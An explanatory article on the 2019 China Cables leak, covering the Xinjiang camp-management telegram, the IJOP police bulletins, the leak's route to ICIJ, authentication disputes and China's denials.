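# The China Cables: the 2019 leak on Xinjiang's camps and police surveillance

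## The camps, the security agencies and how the documents got out

The China Cables are six internal documents from Xinjiang, a region in China's far northwest. The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) published them on 24 November 2019. The longest is an order on how to run the camps where the authorities were holding Uyghurs and other Muslims without trial. Four are short briefings based on results from a police data system, and the sixth is a court's record of one man's sentence. The Chinese government calls the camps vocational education and training centres, and its embassy in London dismissed the documents as fabrications.

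Nearly 11 million Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people with their own Turkic language, live in Xinjiang alongside Kazakhs, Hui Muslims, Tajiks and a large Han community. Han Chinese make up almost 92 per cent of China's population. Xinjiang has been under formal Chinese control since the eighteenth century and is nominally autonomous.

### From the riots of 2009 to the camps

In July 2009 Uyghurs rioted in the regional capital, Ürümqi, and killed nearly 200 people, most of them Han. In *The Spectre of Insecurity*, the political scientist James Leibold uses official Chinese sources to trace what followed. The Communist Party replaced its long-serving regional secretary with Zhang Chunxian, who promised economic growth alongside tighter security and put at least one uniformed officer in every village. Attacks on police and government offices still multiplied. In October 2013 a Uyghur man drove a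 car loaded with petrol along the front of the Gate of Heavenly Peace in Beijing, killing two civilians. The next year militants killed more than 30 people at a railway station in the southwestern city of Kunming, and President Xi Jinping declared a nationwide campaign against terrorism.

Re-education already existed on a small scale by then. Officials in the city of Turpan listed 3,152 people as at risk of extremism and by August 2014 had declared 3,087 of them transformed. That was about 1 per cent of the local Uyghur population. Most re-education took place in one-to-one sessions outside the farming season, although Yining county was trying out group courses of seven to twenty days.

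Internment expanded after Chen Quanguo moved from Tibet to become regional Party secretary in August 2016. Leibold dates the planning of mass internment to the months after his arrival. On 14 February 2017 three Uyghurs killed five civilians with knives near Hotan, and the regional justice department then ordered "concentrated transformation" centres to be created throughout southern Xinjiang. By March and April officials were sending thousands of people to them. Adrian Zenz, a German researcher who also had a part in the story of the leak, later estimated that the camps held about a million people, more than a tenth of adult Uyghurs, at up to 1,200 sites.

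For nearly a year and a half the Party said almost nothing about the camps, and journalists and academics pieced together evidence of them from satellite images, government tenders and the accounts of former detainees. On 13 August 2018 a Chinese official, Hu Lianhe, told a United Nations committee that the centres existed and taught job skills and law. In October the chairman of the regional government, Shohrat Zakir, described them at length as training institutions, and a revised regional regulation gave county officials retrospective authority to set them up. A government white paper of August 2019 credited the centres with three years free of terrorist attacks. China had thus acknowledged the centres by the time of the leak, and the dispute had shifted to what went on inside them and whether anyone could leave.

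### Who commanded whom

China has parallel Party and government bodies at each level of administration, and the Party bodies give the orders. In Xinjiang, the regional Party committee, led by Chen, was at the top. Its Political and Legal Affairs Commission directs the police, prosecutors and courts. Zhu Hailun headed that commission in 2017 and was also a deputy secretary of the regional Party, which made him the region's most senior security official.

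The Xinjiang Public Security Bureau is the regional government's police authority and works under the commission's direction. In *Policing East Turkistan* (2023), a guide for the advocacy group Uyghur Human Rights Project, Ben Carrdus translates its name as "Public Security Department" and keeps "bureau" for the prefecture and county offices below it. Those offices run the local police stations.

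Every Chinese province has a commission of this kind, which usually only coordinates, but Xinjiang's did much more. The Japan Times (2021) reported research by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think-tank with Australian and American backing, which found that the commission's budget and duties had grown. *Exposing the Chinese government's oppression of Xinjiang's Uyghurs* (2021), by the institute's researchers in The Strategist, describes how the commission sends leads to neighbourhood committees and police when, for example, a resident has an unexpected visitor or takes a call from abroad.

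The main system used in this work is the Integrated Joint Operation Platform, or IJOP. It pools data from checkpoints, cameras, phones and other sources and lists people for officials to investigate. Police use a mobile app to enter information and run checks. The campaign group Human Rights Watch brought IJOP to public attention in 2018.

The four briefings, known as the bulletins, came from a second Party body, a command of the regional Party committee. The English translation gives its purpose as "Cracking Down and Assaulting on the Front Lines". The China Project's *How China controls Xinjiang* quotes the Australian institute's finding that the commission manages the IJOP through a Counterterrorism and Stability Maintenance Command. The bulletins use only the "front lines" title, so this could be the same command under another name or a different one.

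Zhu wrote a covering note by hand on each bulletin, and these notes are the best evidence in the leak of how officials passed on orders. On the earliest, the Xinjiang Party Committee Command's *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 2* (2017), he asked for the bulletin to be sent quickly to the Party secretaries of the local political and legal commissions, who were to arrange checks. He wrote the same on Bulletin No. 9. On Bulletin No. 20 he again named the commission secretaries and added city Party secretaries in case anything unusual turned up. He listed heads of police among the recipients only on Bulletin No. 14, and put them last, after the Party secretaries and commission secretaries of four southern prefectures. On instructions from Party bodies, the police were to make house visits with other local groups and preserve evidence for prosecutors.

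The camps had a separate management structure. According to Carrdus, a county-level government agency runs them with help from the education, health and police offices, while the Party keeps control through the commission's own chain of command. The 2017 order on the camps fits this account. In it, the commission told its counterparts in the prefectures and cities to set up leading groups under local Party secretaries, in which the police would be one department among several.

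### What the leak contains

That order is the Xinjiang Party Political and Legal Affairs Commission's *Opinions on further strengthening and standardizing vocational skills education and training centers* (2017). It is usually called the telegram, after the words "State Organ Telegram" in its heading. The Chinese text is nine pages long. The four bulletins total eleven pages, including two and a half for No. 2.

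| Document | Date | Issuer | Subject | Secrecy marking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telegram, New Secret 5656 | November 2017 | Political and Legal Affairs Commission | Running the re-education camps | Secret |
| Bulletin No. 2 | 16 June 2017 | Front-line command | People from Xinjiang with foreign nationality, or with papers from Chinese consulates | Secret |
| Bulletin No. 9 | 21 June 2017 | Front-line command | People who repeatedly opened and closed accounts; contacts abroad | Secret |
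| Bulletin No. 14 | 25 June 2017 | Front-line command | One week's results in four southern prefectures | Secret |
| Bulletin No. 20 | 29 June 2017 | Front-line command | Users of a file-sharing app | Secret |
| Court document | 2018 | Criminal court, Chakilik county | One man's sentence | None |

ICIJ supplied the month of the telegram. The published English translation lacks a final page and gives only the year, in a reference number.

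The English versions of the telegram and the bulletins are marked "Confidential", but ICIJ's articles call them "secret". The difference seems to come from translation. ICIJ gives the Chinese mark on the telegram as *ji mi*, which it says is the middle of China's three tiers of secrecy. Zenz told ICIJ that this grade covers secrets whose release would severely harm national security and interests.

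Unlike the other leaked documents, the court document is in Uyghur and was never classified. It concerns prison, which in Xinjiang is a separate system from the camps, with charges, judges and a fixed term. The Irish Times' *China Cables* describes the defendant as a 50-year-old road construction worker and Communist Party member who had left education after primary school. In December 2016 he told his colleagues not to swear or watch pornography, and to pray before they ate, or they would become unbelievers. He also told them to refuse food from women who did not pray and from people who smoked and drank. He called those who did not pray "Han Chinese kafirs", using an Arabic word for unbelievers.

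Police detained him in August 2017. The first charge was inciting extreme thoughts. A second charge, inciting ethnic hatred and discrimination, followed eight months later and presumably rested on the remark about the Han. The witnesses were co-workers with Uyghur names. His lawyer disputed nothing and asked for leniency because he was a first-time offender with little education, and the court sentenced him to ten years in prison.

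Radio Free Asia's *Court Employees Confirm Case of Jailed Uyghur Detailed in China Cables* describes the broadcaster's phone calls to the court. One official confirmed that the three judges served there, another remembered such a case from 2018, and a third gave the man's name, which The Irish Times had withheld for his protection. The calls are good evidence for the court document, but they do not verify the whole leak, as Radio Free Asia took them to, because the telegram and the bulletins came from other offices and need separate checks.

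### The route out

ICIJ has disclosed little about how it got the papers. Its *Read the China Cables Documents* attributes them to "a chain of exiled Uighurs" without naming any of the exiles.

In December 2019 Asiye Abdulaheb, a Uyghur former journalist living in the Netherlands, told the Dutch newspaper *de Volkskrant* that she was a source for the documents. In June 2021 she gave evidence to the Uyghur Tribunal, an unofficial inquiry in London. The transcript and her *Witness Statement* (2021) spell her surname Abdulahad.

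By her account, a source "inside" gave the file to someone outside China, whom she will not identify. That person contacted several others, heard nothing back, and sent it to her on 23 June 2019. The same day, she posted one page, signed by Zhu Hailun, on Twitter to see who would react. Zenz and another researcher, Rian Thum, got in touch and asked her to take it down, and she sent them material from the file, 24 pages in all. Thum also introduced her to a reporter she remembers as working for The New York Times. She says the reporter thought the material was too sensitive for one outlet to publish alone, and that Zenz and the newspaper then decided to approach other media, including ICIJ.

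Zenz confirmed part of her account. Lehren's *Woman in Netherlands says she leaked secret Chinese documents on Uighur 're-education'* reports that he told NBC News that he had contacted her after seeing the tweet and that she then gave him the rest. The page count is also plausible. The telegram takes up nine pages and the bulletins eleven, which leaves four, about right for a short court record, if her file included it.

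Other details are less reliable. She describes the June file as information about hundreds of detained people, which seems to fit the Karakax List better than the China Cables. The Karakax List is a register of detainees from one county that several outlets published separately. She told the tribunal that the two had been halves of one file, so she may have conflated them.

The last step, how the documents reached ICIJ, is the least certain because no one has said publicly who handed them over. Zenz said he did not. ICIJ reported the woman's claim in *Uighur Woman Tells Dutch Newspaper She Shared Leaked Chinese Government Documents* but declined to discuss its sources. None of this contradicts her, since Zenz could have told ICIJ about the documents without providing them.

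Abdulaheb also described a campaign to find out what she had and to stop her. From July 2019, people posing as well-known Uyghur activists and journalists wrote to her asking for the documents, but their bad spelling gave them away. Hackers got into her email and Facebook accounts. A message in Uyghur threatened that her body would end up in the rubbish bin outside her door.

In September an old friend invited her ex-husband, Jasur Abibula, to Dubai after three years without contact. There, she says, Chinese state security agents drove him into the desert and told him that if he died there, nobody would find his body for decades. They also offered him money and sent him home with a USB stick that would let them monitor her computer. She and Abibula gave the stick to the Dutch police and later went to the press, hoping that publicity would protect them. Her account of what happened in Dubai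 comes from Abibula. She attributes the anonymous threats to the Chinese authorities, but it is unclear how she could know who sent them.

ICIJ shared the documents with 17 media partners. More than 75 journalists in 14 countries worked on them before publication and interviewed over 40 Uyghurs in ten countries.

On 16 November 2019, eight days before the China Cables came out, The New York Times published a separate and much larger leak, the 403-page Xinjiang Papers. The newspaper said they came from a member of the Chinese political establishment who hoped Party leaders, including Xi, would be held to account. The papers include internal speeches in which Xi called for an all-out struggle against terrorism and separatism after the 2014 railway station attack.

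The China Cables contain nothing comparable from Beijing, and the most senior name on them is Zhu's. *Peering into China's Decision-Making*, a paper from the London defence think-tank RUSI, groups the cables with the Karakax List as strong evidence of how officials carried out the policy but weaker evidence of how the leadership arrived at it.

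## The order on running the camps, and whether the leak is genuine

Zenz (2019) reports in *Wash Brains, Cleanse Hearts* that the Political and Legal Affairs Commission sent the telegram at the highest level of urgency, which gave offices one day to deal with it. The telegram's 25 points cover security, teaching, the grading of detainees, release and staffing. The commission calls the detainees "students" throughout.

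### Locks, guards and secrecy

The first seven points concern security, and the most detailed covers preventing escapes. Staff must double-lock dormitory, corridor and floor doors, and relock them as soon as anyone passes through. Each camp needs a police station at its front gate, high guard posts, patrol routes, alarms and internal partitions. Staff must guard against escapes during lessons, meals, toilet breaks, baths, medical treatment and family visits. Detainees may leave only because of illness or other special circumstances, and must have an escort to "accompany, monitor and control them".

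The order requires cameras to cover dormitories and classrooms without blind spots. Detainees may not have phones, and may contact the outside world only during set activities. The Xinjiang Party Political and Legal Affairs Commission also told camps to use "secret forces" and "information officers" to stop people from banding together. The anthropologist Darren Byler, in *A Xinjiang scholar's close reading of the China Cables*, takes this to mean that detainees would inform on each other. That is plausible, but the text does not identify the informants.

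Other security points cover earthquakes, fire and disease. Camps with more than a thousand people must have dedicated staff for food safety and epidemic prevention. Byler infers from this that the camps were overcrowded. Size alone does not show overcrowding, but elsewhere the commission admits to a shortage of classrooms and asks for faster building.

The order's last point covers secrecy. Staff may not take phones or cameras into the teaching and management areas or post pictures online, and nobody may aggregate or circulate important data. Zenz suspects that the commission wanted to conceal how many people the camps held. The only reason given in the surviving text is that the work is highly sensitive.

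The police have a limited role in the camps. They man the gate stations, and nearby police stations coordinate with the camp's patrols, but officers may not carry guns into the detainees' zone. Staff must enter each detainee's arrival and departure in the IJOP, which the commission describes as a public security platform. After detainees are released, police stations help to watch them. Education departments handle textbooks and exams. The order does not specify which agency employs the guards inside.

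### Mandarin, confession and points

Detainees study Mandarin, law and job skills every day, with Mandarin as the priority. Teachers must give the law and skills lessons in Mandarin too, and camps should gradually bring it into daily life. Detainees take weekly, monthly and quarterly tests. Camps may pay detainees with good Mandarin to teach the others.

Under the heading of ideological education, staff are to hold individual talks and promote "repentance and confession", so that detainees come to see their past behaviour as illegal, criminal and dangerous. If someone resists, several staff members should work on that person. Zenz translates the prescribed treatment as "assault-style re-education", a much harsher phrase than anything in the published English version. That version is rough in places. It lists haemorrhoids among the epidemic diseases, for example, so arguments that depend on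 a single English word need some caution.

Each camp has three management areas: very strict, strict and general. Detainees start in one based on an initial screening and can later move between them depending on their performance. Each detainee has a fixed bed, classroom seat and place in the queue. Staff award points for ideological transformation, study and discipline, total them every month and year, and link the score "directly to rewards, punishments, and family visits".

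Byler's most serious charge is that Zhu Hailun "appears to explicitly encourage the abuse of detainees" in the rules on behaviour. The instruction is to "increase the discipline and punishment of behavioral violations". It names no punishment and does not mention force, so "explicitly" is too strong. Byler has a better argument in the fact that the commission forbids attacks on staff but sets no limit on what staff may do to detainees. An order to punish more, without limits and out of public view, leaves plenty of room for abuse, but this is an inference about its likely effect.

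Readers also disagree about the ban on "abnormal deaths". Byler thinks it hints that staff should pass deaths off as natural, whereas ICIJ counts it among the provisions for detainees' welfare. The ordinary meaning, that staff must prevent such deaths, seems more likely to me.

### How a detainee gets out

Suppose a detainee arrived in November 2017, when the order was new, and did everything the staff wanted. Release would have been impossible before November 2018, because the minimum stay is one year. By then the detainee would also need to be in the general management area, with enough points both overall and in each category. The original "problem" must have become less serious, and there must be no other obstacle. The case then goes through these steps:

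1. An evaluation team under the camp's Party secretary writes an opinion.
2. Officials run a fresh IJOP check, which must turn up no new problems.
3. The case goes to the county bureau responsible for the camps, and the county's leading group reviews it.
4. The prefecture's bureau makes the final evaluation, subject to the approval of local Party committee officials.

The procedure includes no judge, lawyer or appeal. Approval leads to another three to six months of intensive skills training, not release. The detainee in our example would finish between February and May 2019 at the earliest. Officials would then help the person find work, and police stations, judicial offices and other local bodies would keep them in their "line of sight" for another year, into 2020.

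The Los Angeles Times' *Secret documents reveal how China mass detention camps work* (2019) stressed that "vocational skills improvement" came only after a year in the camps. This is true of the intensive course, but the order also lists skills among the daily subjects from the start. ICIJ and Byler think the employment rules support reports of forced labour. The skills course was compulsory. The commission told officials to help those who wanted work, and to fit the training to their wishes and "the needs of society". The order does not require anyone to accept a job, but few people under police watch would have felt free to refuse one.

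### What former detainees describe

The telegram is evidence of what officials ordered, but other sources are needed to establish what staff did. The UN human rights office, OHCHR (2022), interviewed 40 people with first-hand knowledge of Xinjiang, 26 of whom had been detainees or had worked in facilities there. Consistent with the telegram, none of the former camp detainees had been able to leave or go home for a visit, and all described a heavy presence of armed guards.

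The order matches the interviewees' accounts less closely on family contact and length of stay. The commission required a phone call with relatives every week and a video call every month. About half of the interviewees had only occasional, closely monitored calls or visits, and the other half had no contact. Stays generally ranged from two to 18 months, so some people got out before the supposed minimum.

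The deaths and violence that former detainees describe are even further from what the welfare rules required. Mihrigul Tursun told a US commission in 2018 that she had seen nine women die in detention. Sayragul Sauytbay, another former detainee, described guards beating prisoners with electrified truncheons. People who reach safety abroad and agree to talk are not a random sample, but their accounts suggest that camps enforced the security rules far more consistently than the rules protecting detainees.

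### The checks before publication

ICIJ's main outside expert was James Mulvenon, a specialist in authenticating classified Chinese documents. He found that the Chinese-language papers "adhere 100% to all of the classified document templates that I've ever seen". ICIJ's main report lists his employer as SOS International, a contractor for several US government agencies, while its documents page lists Defense Group Inc. His comparison rules out a clumsy fake, but not a forgery by someone who had seen genuine classified papers. ICIJ does not describe the templates he used.

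The evidence on Zhu's signature is second-hand. Two people told ICIJ's sources that they had seen his signature before and were certain the handwriting was his. ICIJ found their explanations convincing but did not publish them or name the two people. Their testimony matters most for the bulletins, on which Zhu wrote whole notes. Several unnamed intelligence sources also vouched for the documents, but outsiders cannot assess their assurances.

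Zenz gave more of his reasoning. He compared the telegram's layout with that of two unclassified Xinjiang telegrams he had obtained separately, and its language and content with many other government papers. Other researchers can check those comparisons, but they cover only the telegram. Zenz was also not independent of the leak, since Abdulaheb had sent him the documents. KALW's *Leaked Documents Offer A Peek Inside China's Detention Of Uighurs* (2019) introduced him as someone who had been working with ICIJ. In his favour, Abdulaheb recalls that he and Rian Thum insisted on authenticating the papers before anyone published them.

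The published telegram is missing its final page and the start of point 22, and the point on secrecy breaks off in mid-sentence. These gaps make the telegram harder to date. ICIJ dates it to November and Zenz to 5 November, a date that does not appear in the English translation. He may have taken the day from the red receipt stamp on the title page, where he blacked out the year and a number to protect the source. If so, 5 November is the day an office received the telegram, and the commission could have issued it slightly earlier. The missing last page might have shown when it was issued.

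### China's denials

China's ambassador in London, Liu Xiaoming, called the documents "pure fabrication and fake news", according to Radio Free Asia's *Newly Leaked Official Chinese Documents Include Operating Manual For Xinjiang Internment Camps*. His embassy said in a written statement that there were "no such documents or orders for the so-called 'detention camps'", and that anyone who wanted authoritative information could read the government's seven white papers. It said trainees learned Mandarin, law and job skills, could go home regularly, and could ask for leave to look after their children. It also said Xinjiang had suffered thousands of terrorist incidents between the 1990s and 2016, but none in the three years since.

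On 25 November the foreign ministry spokesman Geng Shuang accused certain Western media of fabricating news to smear China's counter-terrorism work, according to CGTN's *China says security and growth best proof of its Xinjiang policy* (2019). Two days later, in a statement reported by China Daily, the Xinjiang government denied that the centres restricted anyone's freedom or had ever held a foreigner. It also denied any surveillance or restriction of communications in Xinjiang. The government said that more than 1,000 visitors from over 90 countries had seen the centres since the end of 2018, and that many had praised them.

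None of these statements identifies a mistake in the documents, such as a wrong reference number or an official in the wrong post. As worded, the embassy's denial could also be literally true even if the telegram is real, because the telegram is an order about vocational training centres and never uses the term "detention camps".

The broader claims can be tested without the leak. In its August 2019 white paper, the government described the centres as residential and said that people entered them after decisions by courts or police. OHCHR points out that such attendance is not voluntary. China's counter-terrorism law also requires telecoms companies to monitor content and help police with decryption, which is hard to reconcile with a claim of no communications surveillance. The bulletins are relevant to the claim about foreigners, but they are among the disputed papers.

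Beijing had reacted differently to the Xinjiang Papers a week earlier. The China Project's *Xi Jinping on Xinjiang in leaked documents* (2019) notes that the government did not deny their validity. Its denial of the China Cables is not very convincing without any specific evidence of forgery, though one could argue that it means more because the government evidently does not call every leak a fake.

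### The dispute over Zenz

Much of the published work on the Xinjiang leaks depends on one researcher, Adrian Zenz. In *Credibility and the ‘Xinjiang Police Files’* (2022), published by the Libertarian Institute, the lawyer Patrick MacFarlane objects to Zenz's post at the Victims of Communism Memorial Foundation, an anti-communist body in Washington, and alleges statistical errors in his work on birth control. MacFarlane mainly criticises a later leak, the Xinjiang Police Files. Metadata showed that Zenz and a Uyghur activist employed by an American defence contractor had saved some of the published documents. Some documents also contained traditional Chinese characters, which mainland officials do not normally use.

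The foundation replied that the names came from reviewing and translating the files and from an accidental save. It said that nobody had changed the contents and that it had since posted the original files. It blamed the characters on fonts installed on readers' computers. MacFarlane found the font explanation inadequate for files in other formats. The journal that published Zenz's analysis told MacFarlane that two academic reviewers had seen the file data. MacFarlane concedes that he cannot prove forgery and that some or all of the files may be authentic.

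For the China Cables, this criticism is useful because it shows that Zenz's repeated endorsements count as one opinion, not as independent confirmations. His involvement does not make the telegram false. When the Uyghur Tribunal asked Abdulaheb about the charge that Zenz had made the material up, she replied that nobody could invent 137 pages of details about 3,000 people. That is a reasonable defence of the Karakax List, but a much weaker one for a nine-page telegram.

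### What later leaks add

The Karakax List reached Zenz from Abdulaheb only days after the China Cables came out. The list sets out why officials in one county interned 311 people and whether they should release them. Zenz (2020), in *The Karakax List*, finds striking overlaps with the telegram: the same one-year minimum, the same names for the three management areas, and continued monitoring after release. But Zenz also states that both leaks came from the same person inside Xinjiang. If that person forged one, they could have made the other match.

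Some outside evidence supports the list's authenticity. Zenz confirmed the identities of 337 people in it using local government files, official websites and a leaked database from a surveillance company. He also found three of its four camps on satellite images. If the list is genuine, it shows officials applying rules like those in the telegram. About three-quarters of the 311 eventually received a verdict in favour of release.

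The Xinjiang Police Files were leaked separately. According to Zenz (2022), in *The Xinjiang Police Files*, an anonymous hacker took them from the computers of two county police bureaus, Konasheher and Tekes. They include personal data on about 286,000 people and photographs of 2,884 confirmed detainees. Instructions for police at one Konasheher camp cover every escape scenario in the telegram, from lessons to family visits. The telegram had been public since 2019, so a forger could have copied those scenarios, and Zenz acknowledges that someone might plant false evidence based on published material. But he considers the collection too large and varied for anyone but the Chinese state to have produced. Teams from 13 media outlets checked the files themselves, and experts told DW that they were almost certainly authentic.

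A smaller overlap with the Xinjiang Papers may be better evidence, because it is harder to explain by copying. In August 2017, about two months before the telegram, Chen Quanguo demanded the "absolute security" of training facilities and compliance with the "Five Prevents", a list that includes preventing escapes. The telegram contains the same demands. The Xinjiang Papers came through different intermediaries, and the press had published none of them when Abdulaheb received her file in June 2019. Chinese officials often repeat set phrases, so a forger might have found these ones in a less secret document, but one would expect a genuine order to repeat Chen's demands.

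The UN human rights office (OHCHR) found "a number of" documents from five leaks, including the China Cables, "highly likely to be authentic". It had been able to check these documents, and they bore strong signs of official origin. It could not verify others, though it had no indication that they were false. The Diplomat (2022) reported this more broadly, as a finding about all five leaks. The Karakax List is the only leak that OHCHR individually calls highly likely to be authentic. OHCHR describes government documents from the China Cables as appearing credible, without explaining which of the six it had verified or how. It used no leaked document as the sole basis for a finding. It cites the telegram on secrecy and on preventing escapes, both times alongside its interviews with former detainees.

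## The police-data bulletins of June 2017

The telegram set rules for people already in the camps, while the four bulletins, written five months earlier, deal with how officials chose whom to send there. In each bulletin, the front-line command reports the results of an IJOP search and tells local officials what to do about the people it identified.

### How a name became a case

The IJOP first searched records. It could, for example, find everyone who had used a certain app and also had links to an "unauthorized imam", meaning someone who preached or led prayers without state approval. It tagged people accordingly and sent their names to the prefectures, counties and cities. There the police, neighbourhood organisations, visiting work teams and the ten-household groups that the Party had organised for joint defence checked each person and visited homes. Officials then chose between criminal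 detention, "education and training", holding the person for questioning, and surveillance. They reported the result and entered anyone they still distrusted into the IJOP so that it could alert officials later.

In Bulletin No. 14, the Xinjiang Party Committee Command told prefectures to choose the treatment according to the "harmful weights" of a person's tags. One person could have several tags. Belonging to a group in which many people had serious tags raised a person's risk level and the severity of the treatment. The command did not give the weights or the threshold for sending someone to a camp rather than putting them under surveillance.

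In Bulletin No. 20, the Xinjiang Party Committee Command told officials to secure evidence against terrorism suspects and proceed "according to the law". If they could not yet "eliminate suspicion", they were to put the person into "concentrated training" and keep screening. Bulletin No. 2 applies the same rule to people in China with foreign papers. The camps were therefore for people against whom officials did not have a case. Officials could intern someone on the original suspicion alone, but they needed grounds to let the person go. ICIJ noted that none of the leaked documents defines terrorism or extremism, so it is hard to see how anyone could have proved that they had nothing to do with either.

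### One week in southern Xinjiang

Bulletin No. 14 is the most valuable of the four because it reports what happened to the people the IJOP flagged. From 19 to 25 June 2017, the system sent local governments in four southern prefectures the names of 24,412 "suspicious persons". According to the Xinjiang Party Committee Command, officials sent 15,683 of them (64 per cent) to camps, criminally detained 706 (3 per cent) and put 2,096 (9 per cent) under surveillance. Another 5,508 (23 per cent) were "temporarily unable to be detained". In the table below, Kezhou is the short Chinese name for the Kizilsu Kyrgyz prefecture.

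| Prefecture | Names sent | Camp | Criminal detention | Surveillance | Not yet detained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kashgar | 16,354 | 11,165 | none listed | 1,033 | 4,156 |
| Hotan | 3,282 | 2,475 | 542 | none listed | 237 |
| Kezhou | 2,596 | 737 | 85 | 825 | 825 |
| Aksu | 2,380 | 1,306 | 79 | 290 | 290 |
| Stated total | 24,412 | 15,683 | 706 | 2,096 | 5,508 |

The Irish Times concluded that officials considered almost everyone on the list worthy of detention or internment, and selected the rest for closer surveillance. This overstates what had happened by 25 June, when officials had detained about two-thirds of the people on the list, but it is close to what they were trying to do. Of the people they had dealt with, 89 per cent went to a camp or into criminal detention, and the phrase "temporarily unable to be detained" implies that the command expected to detain many of the others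 too.

The bulletin has no category for people whom officials checked and cleared. The four outcomes it lists do not account for 419 people, and even if officials had cleared all of them, they would make up less than 2 per cent of the list. In Kashgar, the outcomes account for all 16,354 people on the list, so none could have been cleared.

Officials also worked fast. The bulletin is dated the last day of the period it covers, so they had at most a week for any case. Kashgar sent an average of about 1,600 people a day to camps, so probably few of the checks were thorough.

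Some of the arithmetic in this bulletin is wrong. The four prefecture totals add up to 24,612, which is 200 more than the stated total. The surveillance figures add up to 2,148 instead of 2,096, and two of them, 825 and 290, reappear among the figures for people not yet detained, which looks like a copying error. The English text also lists Kashgar twice in that last group. The table assigns the second figure to Kezhou, the only prefecture otherwise missing. The breakdowns by locality in the other three bulletins all add up. Comparing the figures with the Chinese documents, which ICIJ offers for download, could show whether the command or the translator made the mistakes. The discrepancies are too small to change the general picture.

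### What went wrong with the lists

Local officials reported six problems to the command:

- Some people lived elsewhere, had moved their household registration or had left.
- Some phones were not registered under real names, or did not match the person.
- Some people were using other people's identity documents.
- Some of those listed were dead, while somebody else went on using their papers.
- Public officials and university students were "difficult to handle".
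- Some people were simply unknown, and nobody could check them.

The list included dead people, but the Xinjiang Party Committee Command did not treat this as a reason to doubt the data. It called people who were hard to check "risks within risks", complained of mediocre work, and told local leaders to supervise the checks personally. If someone had moved, both the old and the new locality were to search for them. If a person's identity did not match or their whereabouts were unknown, officials were to start a pursuit.

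The instructions for the fifth problem were more lenient. Public officials with nothing against them could clear matters up with their employer and sign a guarantee. Students were to receive "criticism and education guidance", and the authorities would deal with them by law only if they found a problem. These two groups, who had an employer or a university behind them, are the only people in the bulletin for whom the command set out a way off the list.

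### Why the week does not give a yearly total

The week's figure of 15,683 can't be multiplied by 52 to estimate a year's internments, even though the result, about 815,000, is close to Zenz's estimate of a million people in the camps. The week began with a visit to Kezhou by a senior official whom the English text calls "Zhu Lulun", presumably Zhu Hailun. He asked the region to push large amounts of data to the prefectures and track the results, so the week's list may well have included a backlog. The same people can't be newly interned every week, and a given search finds fewer new names over time. The figures also cover only four prefectures and leave out both releases and people who reached the camps by other routes. If the bulletin is genuine, it shows how many people the authorities could intern in a week of concentrated effort.

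### The Zapya users

Bulletin No. 20 concerns Zapya, known in Chinese as Kuai Ya, an app for passing files directly between nearby phones. The Irish Times explains that it works over a wi-fi hotspot, which makes it useful where few people have internet access. The authorities feared that people were using it to share violent videos, material about Islam, or views hostile to the Party.

The IJOP counted 1,869,310 Uyghur users of the app since July 2016, or roughly one Uyghur in six. It screened the whole group inside its database and found 40,557 people, about 2 per cent, who also had "harmful tags". The Xinjiang Party Committee Command broke that smaller number down by locality and told officials to investigate those people "one by one". A common version of the story wrongly says that the system flagged all 1.8 million for investigation. ICIJ encouraged this reading when it wrote that the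 bulletin directed local officials to screen almost two million users.

The tagged users included 3,925 unauthorized imams, 5,576 people associated with them, and 594 people associated with someone who had gone abroad and stayed there. The largest group was 26,602 "criminal detainees", though it is unclear from the translation whether they were still in custody. Only 32 users had, in the command's view, joined terrorist organisations such as the East Turkestan Islamic Movement. All the categories together add up to 42,156, more than the number of users tagged, presumably because some people fell into more than one.

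A Uyghur who used Zapya might be put on the list for also knowing someone the authorities suspected, but not for using the app alone. Localities had three days to report back, so Kashgar, with 15,635 names, had to check more than 5,000 people a day. Anyone whose case was still in doubt at the end was to be sent to a camp.

### Foreign passports and closed accounts

Bulletin No. 2 starts with 1,535 people from Xinjiang who had taken a foreign nationality and applied for Chinese visas. Of these, 637 had entered China since June 2016. IJOP data showed that 75 of them were in the country, including 26 Turkish and 23 Australian citizens, and did not rule out that the other 562 were there too. If officials could not rule out terrorism in a person's case, the Xinjiang Party Committee Command wanted them to deport that person if they had cancelled their Chinese citizenship, and send them to "education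 and training" if they had not.

The instruction applied only to people whom China still regarded as its own citizens, so ICIJ's reading of it as proof that holding foreign nationals in the camps was "an explicit policy objective" is a little too broad. The instruction does suggest how the Xinjiang government could deny ever having held a foreigner, since officials could intern a woman with an Australian passport and still count her as Chinese.

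The second list in the bulletin names 4,341 people who had obtained documents from Chinese embassies and consulates, of whom 1,707 were apparently in China. If officials could not rule out terrorism, they were to intern those in the country and arrest those abroad "the moment they cross the border". The IJOP evidently had access to consular records, but it is unclear from the command whether diplomats supplied them for this purpose. Officials were also to run similar checks on anyone from Xinjiang who later took foreign nationality or renewed papers at a Chinese mission. The Xinjiang Documentation Project's *Translation of Integrated Operating Platform Work Instructions*, from an archive at the University of British Columbia, contains other instructions for IJOP staff, which similarly include students abroad and Kazakh citizens among the people under suspicion.

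Bulletin No. 9 concerns 4,122 people who had used one identity card to open and close an account, apparently a phone account, at least three times since September 2015. The Xinjiang Party Committee Command told localities to review them individually and to report on detention within three days. It also claimed that network blocks and the removal of "harmful software" had cut communication between China and abroad to fewer than ten people a day. That figure can hardly cover all calls and messages, and probably refers to some narrower kind that the police were tracking. The Xinjiang government later denied the communications controls that the command boasted of here.

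### "Arrest by algorithm"

The phrase "arrest by algorithm" comes from the headline of ICIJ's main story, which describes how the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) uses artificial intelligence to select whole categories of residents for detention. James Mulvenon, the expert who checked the documents, went further, telling ICIJ that the IJOP substitutes artificial intelligence for human judgement and calling it a "cybernetic brain".

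The bulletins give little evidence that the IJOP used artificial intelligence or machine learning. The English translations never mention either. The closest they come is "the adjustment of identification models" in Bulletin No. 9, a phrase the command does not explain, and the search in that bulletin consists of counting closed accounts. Bulletins 2 and 20 compare one set of records with another, and a competent clerk with access to the same databases could have produced the lists. Bulletin 14 leaves more room for a sophisticated method, because the command does not say how the IJOP arrived at the figure of 24,412.

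Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) shows more clearly how the system worked. The group obtained a copy of the IJOP's mobile app in early 2018 and had Cure53, a Berlin security company, reverse-engineer a version dated November 2017. Officials used the app to collect personal details, report suspicious circumstances and carry out investigations prompted by the system. The system could prompt an investigation when somebody used more electricity than "normal", carried a phone registered to another person, or left their home area without permission. The app also classed 51 network tools, including WhatsApp, as suspicious, and its instructions directed officials to look out for people who avoided their neighbours or avoided using their own front door.

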